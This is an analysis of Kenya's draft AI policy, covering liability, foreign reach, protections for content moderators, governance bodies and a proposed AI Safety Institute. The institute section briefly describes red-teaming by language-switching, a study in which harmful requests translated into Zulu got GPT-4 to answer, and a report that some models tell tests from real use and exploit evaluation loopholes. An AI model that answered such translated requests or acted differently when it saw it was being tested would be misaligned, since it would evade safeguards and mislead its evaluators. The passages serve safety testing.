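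The draft policy would require high-risk AI systems to have both an impact assessment and an independent audit. An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the responsible organisation will do about it. In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether the system behaves as the organisation claims. Requiring both is sensible because a company has an incentive to judge its own product favourably.

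It is less certain what the assessment would have to examine. Techpoint Africa calls it mandatory for high-risk systems. But Kambua reports that CIPESA has asked for mandatory human rights and gender assessments of the same systems, which suggests that the draft does not already require them. The ministry may intend a general assessment that could leave out rights and gender, or CIPESA may have found the wording too weak to count as a requirement.

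Human oversight means a person can stop or change the system's decisions. A clerk who approves 300 benefit refusals a day because the software suggested them provides only nominal oversight. Regulations could address this by setting a minimum time for each case or requiring agencies to record how often staff overrule the system.

Accounts differ on who would have to tell people that they are dealing with an automated system. Techpoint Africa describes this duty as part of the rules for public bodies. Ogada presents being told as a general right, in an article that also covers private services such as lending and insurance. A general right would matter more to most people, who probably deal with a lender's or phone company's software more often than with a ministry's.

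People could also ask for an explanation of a decision, have a human review it and seek redress if it was wrong. The drafters add that disclosure should not replace any of these. A bank could publish 40 pages on how its model works without telling a customer why it turned her down. She needs a specific reason that she can check and dispute, such as "your income was too irregular over the past six months".

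The draft policy may go further than the Data Protection Act, because Ogada's account of the right to question important decisions does not mention the act's limit to "solely" automated ones. If a future act leaves out the word "solely", a lender could no longer avoid the rule by having an employee sign each score, but little will change if the new act copies the existing wording.

Organisations that handle personal data already have some of these duties. The *AI Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) has sections on registration, privacy by design, data protection officers and data protection impact assessments for AI systems. The policy would add the most duties where an AI system can hurt people without processing data about them, for instance by miscalculating the load on a power line.

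Issaias and Khaoma expect incident-reporting rules to cover how organisations investigate and respond to failures, misuse, cybersecurity incidents and safety events. It is still unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report, how quickly an organisation must report it, and to whom. A low threshold would give officials too many reports of trivial chatbot errors, while a high one might mean they hear about a faulty medical system only after it has hurt several patients.

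The lawyers also list safeguards against manipulative or deceptive systems, protection for children and other vulnerable groups, and rules on the material developers use to train models. The training rules would protect Kenyan creative works, language resources, traditional knowledge and cultural heritage. This partly answers Muchiri's criticism of the AI Strategy, but the ministry has not yet decided who could refuse on a community's behalf.

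### A foreign credit-scoring model in Nairobi

An invented example shows how the requirements would work together. A lender in Nairobi has used the same credit-scoring model since 2025. A company in Lisbon built it, and a reseller in Johannesburg sold it to the lender. The model scores 20,000 applications a month based on each applicant's mobile-money history, and the lender refuses anyone who scores too low. In this example, the policy takes effect on 1 July 2027, and an AI act and its regulations follow on 1 January 2029.

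The draft policy covers all three companies. The lender uses the model in Kenya for business, so the exemption for personal use does not apply. The Lisbon company has no office in Kenya, but it is covered because the lender relies on its system and uses the output there. The reseller is covered as a vendor serving the Kenyan market.

A model that approves loans would very probably fall in the high-risk tier, since Ogada names loan approvals among the services facing stricter controls. Someone refused a loan may be unable to pay school fees or restock a shop.

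The draft policy would require the lender to have an impact assessment and an independent audit, tell applicants that software scores them, explain refusals, give a person the power to overturn them, and report serious failures. The lender could not do all of this alone, because only the Lisbon company knows what data it trained the model on and how it tested the model. The lender would need a contract that entitles it to that information. A lender that signed in 2025 probably has no such clause, and a small Kenyan customer may struggle to get one.

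According to Khusoko, systems already running when the policy takes effect would have a grace period of two years to complete a retrospective risk assessment, or three years if they are high-risk. The lender's deadline would therefore be 1 July 2030, while a lower-risk system would have until 1 July 2029. By 1 July 2030 the lender would have scored 720,000 applications since the policy took effect, 240,000 of them in the extra year.

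The draft gives the most time to the systems that can do the most harm, which seems backwards, but there are decent practical reasons to allow more time for the full assessment. A high-risk assessment takes longer and depends on documents from foreign developers, and Kenya may not have many people who can audit a credit model. A short deadline could also force a hospital or lender to switch off a system that many people rely on before it had a replacement. These reasons hardly apply to simpler duties. The lender could tell applicants about the model within a month and let a member of staff reconsider refusals soon after. The drafters could set early dates for notice, human review and incident reporting and keep the three years for the assessment.

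Khusoko describes the grace period as applying only to the retrospective assessment. It does not say when the other duties would begin for an existing system.

The deadlines are also circular, because the lender has to know its model's tier to know its deadline but would normally learn the tier by assessing the risk. A company that wanted more time could call its system high-risk and take three years, even if the system then turned out to be low-risk. An official list of high-risk uses, published on the first day, would solve most of this problem.

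New systems have no grace period and must comply once the regulations are in force. A rival that opened in January 2029 with a newer and fairer model would have to meet the rules at once, while the older lender would have another 18 months to finish its assessment. That gives the older lender a reason to delay replacing its 2025 model. Kenya will also need a rule for when a changed model counts as new. Credit models need regular retraining, and a model with new data and a different cut-off may treat people quite differently under the same product name. The EU's AI Act applies its rules to older high-risk systems if their design changes significantly. Without a similar rule, a company in Kenya could keep the three-year grace period while changing nearly everything in its system.

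The three-year grace period starts with the policy, which is not legally binding. Under the assumed dates, if Parliament had not passed an act by July 2030, the lender could miss its deadline without breaking any law. The grace period will have effect only if the act repeats it, and Parliament might then choose a different starting date.

### Liability among developers, deployers and vendors

Suppose the model gives people lower scores for irregular income, and so rejects thousands of market traders who have always repaid their loans. At present, general law would determine who was liable to them, and a trader would have to work out which of three companies in three countries had made the mistake.

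Issaias and Khaoma write that future legislation would allocate liability, accountability, insurance and redress among developers, deployers, operators, vendors and users. The deployer is the organisation that puts a system into use, in this case the lender. The ministry accepts that each company's responsibility should depend on its role, but it leaves the exact division to the legislation. The lawyers rightly connect this to transparency, explainability and auditability, because nobody can divide the blame without records of what each company did.

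The law could divide it along these lines:

- the developer answers for faults in the model, such as training data that left out people with irregular incomes;
- the vendor answers for false promises, for instance if it sold the model as tested in Kenya when nobody had tested it there;
- the deployer answers for how it used the model, including the cut-off it chose and any complaints it ignored.

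This would be hard to apply to the market traders' case, which would involve all three companies. The Lisbon company might say it had warned against using the model on informal workers, the reseller might have failed to pass the warning on, and the lender might have seen the refusals pile up and done nothing. If the traders had to prove each company's share, most would give up. Letting them claim everything from the lender, which they can find and sue in Nairobi, would be kinder. The lender could then seek repayment from its suppliers for their shares. But small lenders might avoid AI altogether or have to buy expensive insurance.

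Somewhat surprisingly, the lawyers' list also includes users. That makes sense if it means professionals who ignore a system's instructions, but would make much less sense if it covered a borrower who mistyped her income in an app.

### How far the rules reach abroad

The Lisbon company sold its model to a reseller, which sold it to a Kenyan lender. The framework would cover the company even if it never advertised in Kenya and did not know that anyone there used its product. Issaias and Khaoma criticise the draft for lacking a clear threshold based on whether a company intentionally offers its system to the Kenyan market.

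The word "accessed" causes most of the trouble. A student in Kisumu who opens a free translation tool has accessed it in Kenya, and that may be enough to make the requirements apply to a developer in Brazil with two employees. The developer cannot follow the rules of every country where someone might visit its website, so it will either ignore Kenya's rules or block Kenyan users, neither of which helps the student.

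One argument for wide reach is that Kenyans use many AI systems from companies with no office in the country. A rule that covered only local firms would miss most of the powerful systems while burdening their Kenyan competitors. A test based only on intention would also be easy to evade, since a company could put "not intended for use in Kenya" in its terms and keep serving Kenyan customers. EU law uses both kinds of test. The EU's data protection law covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and its AI Act applies to foreign providers whose systems produce output used in the EU.

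Kenya's drafters could keep the output test and drop access alone as a ground for coverage. They could also limit the heavier duties to companies that have paying customers or many users in Kenya, or that know an important decision there depends on their system. The draft already includes a foreseeability test, but it apparently applies only to effects. If it applied to the whole clause, the clause would no longer cover the Brazilian developer, but it would still cover the Lisbon company once the lender had told the company about the model's use in Nairobi.

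The ministry's proposed partial answer is to let a company's compliance with a "substantially equivalent" foreign regime count in Kenya. The EU's AI Act also treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the Lisbon company will need much of the same paperwork at home and could send copies to Nairobi.

But the Cabinet Secretary would first have to decide that the foreign regime is adequate, and the criteria and procedure are still to come. Trading partners will lobby a minister who makes these decisions without published criteria, and companies cannot plan around recognition until the minister decides. Recognition also would not supply the missing threshold. It would make compliance cheaper for companies from countries with strict AI laws, but the Brazilian developer would gain nothing unless Kenya recognised Brazilian rules.

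A system with equivalent foreign paperwork may be less safe in Kenya. A credit model can pass every European test on salaried people with bank accounts and still misjudge a Kenyan trader who handles all their finances through mobile money. Kenya could reasonably accept foreign security checks and technical documents, which are much the same everywhere, but it should require lenders to test their models on Kenyan applicants.

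Kenya would also have trouble enforcing its rules against a company with no staff or property in the country. Officials would probably tell the lender to stop using the model until the Lisbon company cooperated. This approach would not work for a foreign website that people use directly, because no Kenyan business would be involved.

### Data annotators and content moderators

The model's makers may have employed people in Nairobi long before any lender there used it. Data annotators label text, images and audio so that AI models can learn from them, and content moderators review and remove harmful material from online platforms. Kenya has become a large centre for both. Mwanaspoti's *AI giants face new minimum pay, mental healthcare rule in Kenya* quotes the draft's finding that existing rules give these workers too little protection for mental wellbeing and leave employers insufficiently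 accountable. The ministry proposes:

- guidelines with minimum standards for written contracts, psychological support, complaints procedures and working conditions;
- a duty of care, which includes limiting exposure to harmful content, providing mental health support and keeping surveillance of staff proportionate;
- a "fair-pay-reference framework" with public benchmarks for annotation, moderation and AI quality evaluation, calibrated against international rates;
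- reports in which employers disclose their pay against those benchmarks.

The standards would apply to local firms and to international ones that work through contractors. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* describes this as extending accountability to the technology companies that commission the work.

Some moderators in Kenya earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, while American moderators average $21 to $27, according to Mwanaspoti. The top of the Kenyan range is less than a fifth of the bottom of the American one.

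Mwanaspoti promises minimum pay in its headline, but a benchmark is not a minimum wage. Unless a law prohibited it, a company could report that it pays half the benchmark and keep paying that rate. Publicity might still help, because workers would know what to ask for and clients might not want to appear at the bottom of a pay ranking. Much also depends on what "calibrated" means. If the ministry adjusts American pay for Kenyan living costs, the benchmark might be only modestly above current wages. If it sets the benchmark close to American pay, companies will probably send the work to India or the Philippines, which also have many young people looking for jobs.

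Workers have good reason to worry about that. In April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Nothing suggests that labour rules caused Meta's exit, but when the government discusses pay, employers will surely bring up how many jobs depended on one client.

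### The court cases behind the proposals

Kenyan moderators and annotators who have worked through Sama on projects for Meta and OpenAI describe watching killings, child abuse and rape for hours, with little or no psychological support. Some say they had to review intimate footage that Meta's smart glasses recorded without the consent of the people in it. Sama denies the allegations. ITWeb Africa cites a study by researchers affiliated with KICTANet, which found that 27 percent of the moderators surveyed reported significant mental distress, including anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

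Much of the court dispute has been over whether workers can hold Meta responsible, given that Sama employed them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument, so moderators can pursue their claims in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta owes them compensation. In a separate ruling, a court ordered Meta to provide moderators and annotators with proper medical, psychiatric and psychological support.

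More claims have followed. Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for Sh3.6 billion, or about Sh120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who don't comply. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, though the groups may overlap. The dispute was still going in mid-November 2026, when Ngugi (2026) covered who is accountable for the harm in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. No report of a final judgment on compensation had appeared by early December.

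A recent court ruling may help these workers sooner than the policy can. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that outsourced workers can join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. If moderators organise, they could bargain over counselling and exposure limits without waiting for an AI act. Their position would be weakened by the client's ability to take its contract elsewhere, as the April layoffs showed.

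### Why the worker protections are not yet binding

Issaias and Khaoma state that the draft creates no legally binding obligations. Techpoint Africa's claim that the policy "establishes binding duty-of-care standards" for data workers is therefore wrong, or at least premature. Mwanaspoti quotes wording that supports Issaias and Khaoma, in which the ministry undertakes to "support the development" of pay standards and to "promote the development, enforcement, and compliance" of duty-of-care standards. These are tasks for the government, so an annotator could not sue her employer under them.

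The same holds for the audits, explanations and incident reports. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* says there is currently no regulatory oversight of AI in the country. This overlooks the data protection commissioner, but it fairly describes everything else on the ministry's list.

Some of the proposals don't need to wait for an AI act. Kenya's labour minister can already set minimum wages for particular kinds of work by order, and an order for annotators and moderators, unlike a benchmark, would bind employers. Public bodies could require impact assessments, audits and decent conditions for annotators in their contracts with AI suppliers. Neither step would make Meta answerable for how a contractor treats its staff, which would probably take legislation or a final court judgment.

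Another bill could push the law in the opposite direction. Labour leaders say clauses 10, 11 and 12 of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 would shield multinational technology firms from accountability for digital work (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). The bill was before the National Assembly in July 2026, when the ministry published its draft policy. Moderators, data labellers and their lawyer Mercy Mutemi had campaigned against it in August 2025, when it was in the Senate (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). Nation traces the conflict to December 2024, when President William Ruto intervened publicly in two of the lawsuits.

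The government is proposing to hold technology companies responsible for their contractors' workers. Parliament, meanwhile, is considering a bill that the labour leaders say would protect those companies from the same workers' claims. If Parliament passes the three clauses first, a later AI act would probably have to repeal them to do what the ministry promises.

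## Who would carry out the policy

If Parliament makes the audits, explanations and incident reports compulsory, someone will have to read them and act on them. The ministry proposes a "hybrid" model for this rather than a single AI regulator. A few central bodies would set the direction, while ministries, regulators, counties and others would apply the policy in their own fields. CIPIT lists the parts as a steering committee, a statutory Council, a secretariat in the ministry, technical working groups, and bodies at sector and county level. The Cabinet committee is not on that list because the government set it up separately.

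### The bodies in the hybrid model

It is unclear whether the steering committee or the Council would rank higher. Kambua puts the steering committee at the top, Khusoko says the Council would set strategic direction, and Techpoint Africa says the two would share strategic coordination. Perhaps senior officials on the steering committee would settle matters between ministries, while the Council would bring in outsiders and oversee the policy as a whole. That would be a sensible split, but the drafters need to write it down so that a regulator given conflicting instructions knows which to follow.

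The Council would oversee the policy and coordinate work on AI across ministries, regulators, universities and companies, according to Ogada. The earlier AI Strategy also included plans for "an AI Council or Taskforce" to advise on policy, ethics and oversight (TechArena, 2025). The ministry now wants a statutory body but leaves its powers to the planned AI Governance Act, so it is not yet clear whether the Council could fine a company or make a ministry switch off a faulty system.

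The secretariat would handle daily coordination, give technical support and track results. The people who prepare the agenda and write the briefings often have more say than the members who meet every few months. Khusoko describes the secretariat as supporting the Council, and CIPIT places it inside the ICT ministry. The Council would then rely on staff whose careers depend on the ministry, which supports CIPESA's doubts about the Council's independence.

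The technical working groups would presumably give specialist advice. Kenya used a similar group, along with a steering committee, to guide the drafting of its earlier AI Strategy, according to the OECD.

Sector regulators have the strongest powers today. The data protection commissioner can fine a company that misuses personal data, and the Central Bank licenses digital lenders. Kenya's Constitution makes the 47 counties responsible for most public hospitals and clinics and for much of the work of advising farmers, so they would be among the main buyers of the tools the ministry wants to promote.

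| Body | Main job | Could it start before an act? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Top-level decisions; the register, with the Council | Yes, for national ministries |
| Council | Strategic direction and coordination | Only as an advisory body |
| Secretariat | Daily coordination, support, tracking results | Yes, with the ministry's own staff and money |
| Technical working groups | Specialist advice | Yes |
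| Sector regulators | Applying the policy in their fields | Yes, within their existing acts |
| Counties | Applying the policy in county services | Yes, if each county agrees |

The President could create a weaker Council sooner by an order under the State Corporations Act, which is how Kenya created its ICT Authority in 2013. That Council could coordinate and publish advice, but the order could not give it new powers to punish private companies.

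The Council is unlikely to have legal powers before 2028. The Senate's ICT committee wants the policy to come before an AI law, as Whitehead reported, and any bill that Parliament has not finished by Kenya's general election in August 2027 will lapse.

### A public register of government AI

Under the draft, the steering committee and the Council would keep a central public register of the AI systems that public bodies have deployed, Techpoint Africa reports. Kenyans currently have no single place to find this information. Someone whose application for a cash transfer was rejected could look up whether software played a part in the decision and which agency to ask about it.

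In its comments on a separate set of draft guidance notes, CIPESA warned that critical systems remain unmonitored when nobody holds the state to account for its use of AI in public services and surveillance. CIPESA also wants the register to include companies' independently verified environmental disclosures.

A useful entry in the register would give the system's purpose, supplier and risk tier, a summary of the impact assessment and an address for complaints. A list of product names alone would help few people. If agencies only have to register systems after deploying them, the public will learn about a system when the government has already paid for it and officials have strong reasons to defend it.

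Surveillance systems will be the hardest to include in the register. Police and intelligence agencies will probably ask for an exemption, and they have fair reasons to keep some technical details secret. But an entry could still name the agency and the kind of system. Without that information, the register would cover chatbots on ministry websites but omit the systems with the most power over people.

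The ministry could begin before an act is passed. The Access to Information Act of 2016 already requires public bodies to publish some information without a request, and the government could instruct ministries to list their AI systems within, say, six months. Compelling the counties to do the same would probably take legislation. Even for ministries, an instruction may not be enough. British departments were slow to fill in a similar register after their government made it mandatory in 2024. One remedy would be to withhold payment from an AI supplier until the buyer has published the system's entry.

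### The Cabinet committee

On 30 June 2026, three weeks before the ministry published its draft, President Ruto's Cabinet created the Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee will lead the national AI strategy, coordinate AI policy across government and oversee the development of governance frameworks, according to the official dispatch summarised in *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (Etyang, 2026). Ministers also want it to promote innovation, productivity, better public services and jobs, with "appropriate safeguards".

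By early December, the government had not published a list of the committee's members or said how often they would meet. The committee could settle disputes about hospitals, data workers and money if it included the ministers for health, labour and finance, but would add little to what the ICT ministry can already do if it consisted mainly of the ICT minister and his allies.

The committee's mandate includes both promoting AI and restraining it, and it may find promotion easier. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a policy to make Kenya a leading destination for outsourced work, the industry that employs the content moderators now suing Meta and Sama. Ministers who have promised thousands of outsourcing jobs may hesitate to impose costs on the industry's clients. Any government has to weigh jobs against protections, so this is not an argument against having the committee, but it is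 a reason to have somebody else check AI systems.

Nobody has set out how the Cabinet committee would relate to the Council. Ministers would most likely settle political questions and budgets, and the Council would advise them and coordinate everyone below. That would leave the steering committee with little to do. The simplest solution would be to make it the group of officials who prepare the Cabinet committee's decisions, creating a single chain of command at the top. The Council could then report to Parliament, as CIPESA wants, without also serving as the ministers' staff.

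The Cabinet committee can start work immediately because it doesn't need an act of Parliament. It can direct ministries but not county governments, which answer to their own voters and assemblies.

### CIPIT's case for central coordination

CIPIT makes the best case for having so many bodies, arguing that no single institution can govern AI because the knowledge and legal authority are already spread across many of them. A central AI regulator would know less about medicine than the health regulators and less about lending than the Central Bank. But regulators that work alone may write rules that conflict or leave gaps. CIPIT therefore thinks the model depends on clearly separate mandates, good information sharing, and national priorities that fit what each sector's experts know.

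The Cabinet committee would provide political authority. CIPIT expects it to be able to settle disputes between ministries over mandates and resources, and to decide which of the AI Strategy's main projects come first. A committee of ministers can sometimes get two colleagues to agree, which a secretariat official can't do. CIPIT says all this depends on the committee working as a real link between the Cabinet and the technical bodies.

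The argument is convincing about the need for coordination. It is less convincing that Kenya needs this many layers to get it.

### An X-ray tool for county hospitals

Automated diagnosis for rural healthcare is among the flagship AI projects in the draft. Suppose that the health department of Kakamega County, in western Kenya, wants software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and that a foreign company makes it. The county already has to deal with several bodies under existing law:

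1. The county itself decides whether to buy the software, because it runs the hospitals, and it must follow national procurement law.
2. The data protection commissioner receives an assessment of the privacy risks, which the Data Protection Act requires 60 days before the hospitals start processing the scans.
3. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decides whether the software counts as one and may go on the market.
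4. The health ministry and its Digital Health Agency decide how the software may connect to the national health information system.

The draft policy would add to this list. Because the software would be high-risk, the county would need an impact assessment and an independent audit. The proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute would check the software before it was widely used. The ICT minister would have a say if the company wanted its compliance with foreign rules to count, and the steering committee and Council would enter the software in the register. If the Senate revived its AI Bill, an AI Commissioner could also register and audit the software.

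Suppose the Board approves the software based on foreign trials, and the institute then finds that it misses one in four tuberculosis cases among Kenyan patients with HIV. The Board's approval has legal force, but the institute's finding would be only advice unless an act made it binding. Kakamega could lawfully go ahead with the software, or it could wait for months while the two bodies argued. The Council could call them to a meeting, but nothing yet gives it the power to decide between them. The Cabinet committee might decide, though ministers are poorly qualified to judge an X-ray model.

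The central bodies would help a great deal by sharing trial results and warnings among counties. If a trial on Kenyan X-rays cost Sh10 million and all 47 counties ran their own, they would spend Sh470 million to learn much the same thing. One shared trial would save Sh460 million. If a hospital in Kakamega found the HIV problem after the launch, a secretariat could warn the other 46 counties the same week.

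The layers would reduce fragmentation where bodies need to share tests and warnings, but probably increase it where several bodies can block or approve the same product. The future act could prevent that increase by giving one body the final say in each sector. For medical software, that should probably be the Pharmacy and Poisons Board. The commissioner and the institute would send the Board their findings by a fixed date, and the Board would have to publicly explain any decision to approve a tool against their advice.

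Counties would still have reason to be wary. Techweez reported in October 2026 that the governor of Murang'a County had accused the national government of shutting down the AfyaKE hospital system. Whether or not the accusation was true, a county that fears losing control of its hospital systems will not readily let the national government make its decisions about AI.

### Overlapping mandates

Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots* points out that AI already spans data protection, communications, finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, each with its own institutions. Daniel Omwoyo, an IT expert, told the station that businesses want to know how a new oversight body would work with existing regulators. They also want coordinated sandboxes, so that a start-up does not have to go through several approval processes to test one product.

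Some of the overlap comes from the ICT ministry itself. *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026* (Gichana, 2026) examines the ministry's draft data policy, which proposes a National Data Governance and Emerging Technologies Council. The AI policy proposes a National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council. Both councils would deal with emerging technologies, and because AI systems run on data, they would constantly face the same questions. According to CIPIT, the data policy also cautions against fragmented, stand-alone laws. The obvious remedy is a single council with a data group and an AI group under it, which the ministry could propose before either policy is final.

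### Money, staff and monitoring

According to Khusoko, the draft promises new funding mechanisms but gives no figures for them. The AI Strategy is estimated to cost Sh152 billion, or about Sh30 billion a year. More than a year after the strategy's launch, Capital FM found no allocation specifically for it in the 2026/27 national budget.

Ministries can still pay for AI projects from their ordinary budgets, but money without its own budget line is easy to move elsewhere and hard for Parliament to follow. The financial year began on 1 July, before the draft came out, so the new bodies could hardly have had their own line. Unless Parliament passes a supplementary budget, their first chance to get one will come in July 2027, a month before the election.

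Coordination would be cheap. If the secretariat had 20 staff at Sh5 million a year each, it would cost Sh100 million a year, about a third of 1% of the strategy's yearly cost. The ministry could fund this without waiting for data centres or donors.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. The Joint SDG Fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026) describes an online course on AI in government from UNESCO and the University of Oxford, which senior officials take through the Kenya School of Government. The course should help them ask suppliers better questions, but it will not teach them to test an X-ray model. The hospital regulator, the commissioner, the institute and the independent auditors would all be trying to hire the same few specialists for that work. This is a strong practical argument for fewer bodies, or at least for a pool of experts shared by all the regulators.

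The draft also includes a monitoring and evaluation system, which the ministry wants to use to adapt the policy as technology changes. The office that coordinates the work would also track the results, so the ministry would largely be evaluating itself. An outside evaluator, such as the Auditor-General, would be more credible. The choice of measures matters as much, and the AI Strategy's governance indicators are mostly counts of documents. Better measures would be the share of government AI systems with a published impact assessment, the number of days a county waits for a decision on a medical tool, and how often a human review overturns an automated refusal.

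## The proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute

The Kenya AI Safety Institute would need specialists more than any other body in the draft, because it would have to examine AI systems to find out whether they are safe to use. The Council and the secretariat would mostly coordinate other people's work.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain and the United States created theirs at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Both institutes run experiments on models, report the results to the developer and their own government, and publish some of them. They cannot fine a company or ban a product. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025,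 and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute would test, red-team and benchmark AI models and track incidents, according to Techpoint Africa.

- In model testing, staff might put 500 questions to the chatbot, ask Kenyan midwives to mark the answers, and count the dangerous ones.
- In red-teaming, they would deliberately try to make it fail, perhaps by switching between Kiswahili, English and Sheng (Nairobi slang) until it recommended an unsafe dose.
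- In benchmarking, they would put the same questions to rival products so that a county could compare them.
- In incident tracking, they would record failures after the launch. If the chatbot told a woman in Kilifi to ignore heavy bleeding, clinics elsewhere could get a warning.

Ogada describes a bigger job, in which the institute would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are "widely deployed". The British and American institutes concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models and don't routinely approve hospital software or credit models. Nobody knows how many high-risk systems Kenya will have, but if developers submitted 200 a year and each took two people three weeks to assess, the institute would need about 26 full-time testers for this work alone.

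The institute could manage with far fewer if it wrote the tests, let the independent auditors run them and repeated a sample itself. The draft already requires independent audits of high-risk systems, and these would largely duplicate the institute's own testing unless the work were divided in some such way.

The word "widely" also needs a definition. A company could presumably start in three hospitals before any assessment. That may be useful, because a small trial can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, but the regulations should set the number of sites or patients at which a trial ends.

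### Independence, staff and money

Techpoint Africa calls the institute an "independent technical centre of excellence". Published accounts of the draft do not explain who would appoint the institute's director, whether a minister could dismiss the director, or whether the institute could publish a bad result without permission. They also give no staff numbers, budget or legal powers. The institute's place among the other governance bodies is unclear too, because neither CIPIT's list of those bodies nor Khusoko's description of the hybrid model mentions it.

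An institute can do good work inside a ministry. Britain's belongs to the science department and America's to the Department of Commerce. But Kenya's ICT ministry wants to run flagship AI projects in rural diagnosis, farming and public finance, and the institute would presumably test some of them. A director who depended on the ministry for next year's money would find it awkward to report that one of its projects did not work. Calling the institute "independent" would help less than giving its director a fixed term, giving it a separate budget line and requiring it to publish its results by default.

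Kenya cannot copy the British institute's budget. Britain gave £100 million (roughly Sh17 billion at 2025 exchange rates) to the task force that became its institute. That is more than half the estimated yearly cost of Kenya's AI Strategy. Charging developers for tests would raise some money, but the institute would then depend on the companies it was checking.

### Could it make a foreign developer give access?

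Issaias and Khaoma point out that the draft policy creates no legally binding obligations, so the institute could not compel anyone under the policy alone. An act could give it the power to demand documents and access to models. The Senate's AI Bill would give legal powers to a different body, the office of a Commissioner. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya's Plan To Police Artificial Intelligence Begins With One Office* (2026) describes a Commissioner who could inspect, issue enforcement notices and obtain data. No published account of the draft policy describes the institute as having any of these powers.

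Even an act would be hard to enforce against a company with no presence in Kenya. The British and American institutes have mostly relied on agreements with developers to test models before release. A large AI company has less reason to sign one with Kenya, which is a much smaller market and would need the same engineers' time.

Kenya has more influence over companies that want to sell to Kenyan buyers. A county could refuse to pay for X-ray software until the supplier had let the institute test it, and the Central Bank might ask digital lenders to allow similar tests. So the institute could probably get good access to specialised products, which foreign institutes rarely examine, but its access to the big general-purpose models those institutes already test would probably be poor.

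It could still do a lot without a developer's help. Its staff could open an account with a commercial chatbot and test it as any customer would. In 2023 researchers at Brown University tested GPT-4 this way. They translated harmful requests that it refused in English into Zulu and other less common languages, and got it to answer them. The institute could try the same in Dholuo or Kikuyu. It could also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, and examine them on its own computers for as long as it liked.

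Without access from the developer, the institute could not test a closed model before release, try it with its safeguards switched off, or inspect the training data. A company could also change its model soon after a test without telling anyone. Some companies' terms restrict attempts to break their safeguards, so the institute would need permission for red-teaming or risk losing its accounts.

### Kenya's place in the international network

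Kenya has belonged to the main international network of AI safety institutes since before it planned one of its own. It was not among the governments that agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but it was a member by the first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Philip Thigo, the government's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya there, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

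The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its original aim, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, was to advance the science of AI safety and cooperate on research, good practice and evaluation.

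In 2025 Kenya and several other members jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. They found that safeguards varied between languages and that automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. This is encouraging for the proposed institute, because the work needed Kiswahili speakers more than expensive computers or a developer's permission. It also shows that Kenya can contribute before Parliament passes an act.

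### The safety report at Daystar University

A Kenyan audience heard about the network's concerns in September 2026, at the Daystar University meeting on the International AI Safety Report 2026. The report gives governments evidence without recommending particular policies. Carina Prunkl, its lead writer, also led the research team. Kimaiyo reports that Britain's High Commissioner highlighted the two countries' partnership on AI safety at the meeting, so Britain is involved in this work as well as paying for the policy process.

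It reports that some AI models can tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model could behave well in testing and badly afterwards. This matters a lot for a general-purpose model that helps run a ministry's payments, but little for software that reads X-rays, which can't detect that it is being tested. The institute would need tests that look like ordinary Kenyan work, and it would have to treat incident reports as evidence about a model even if the model has passed its tests.

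The report also puts AI use across Africa, Asia and Latin America below 10 percent of the population, compared with more than half in some regions. Low personal use is a weak reason for Kenya to wait, because it is a poor measure of how many people an AI system could harm. Lenders and hospitals can use AI on people who have never opened a chatbot.

Laban Ayiro, Daystar's vice-chancellor, asked the government to include private universities in AI research because they have the infrastructure and expertise. Including them would be one way to staff the institute without hiring everyone from the same small group of people.

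According to Kimaiyo, Emmanuel Kata, who represented the government, said that the draft policy was still in validation and that public participation would begin once the principal secretary and the Cabinet Secretary had approved it. This is puzzling because the ministry had stopped taking comments five weeks earlier. Kata may have meant a second round of comments, or the newspaper may have misunderstood him. A second round would give the ministry a chance to publish the missing details about the institute.

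### The African AI safety initiative

A week after the Daystar report, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that, according to Thigo, Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration about AI safety. The effort focuses particularly on protecting children. He traced its momentum to a session between President Ruto and French President Emmanuel Macron during the France-Africa Summit in Nairobi.

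Capital FM names only Australia and Britain as partners, which is odd for an African initiative. African governments may well be involved too, and the initiative will need them if it is to be more than Kenya speaking for the continent. The work so far seems to be diplomatic. Capital FM mentions no shared laboratory, staff or budget, and a declaration alone would not provide any testing.

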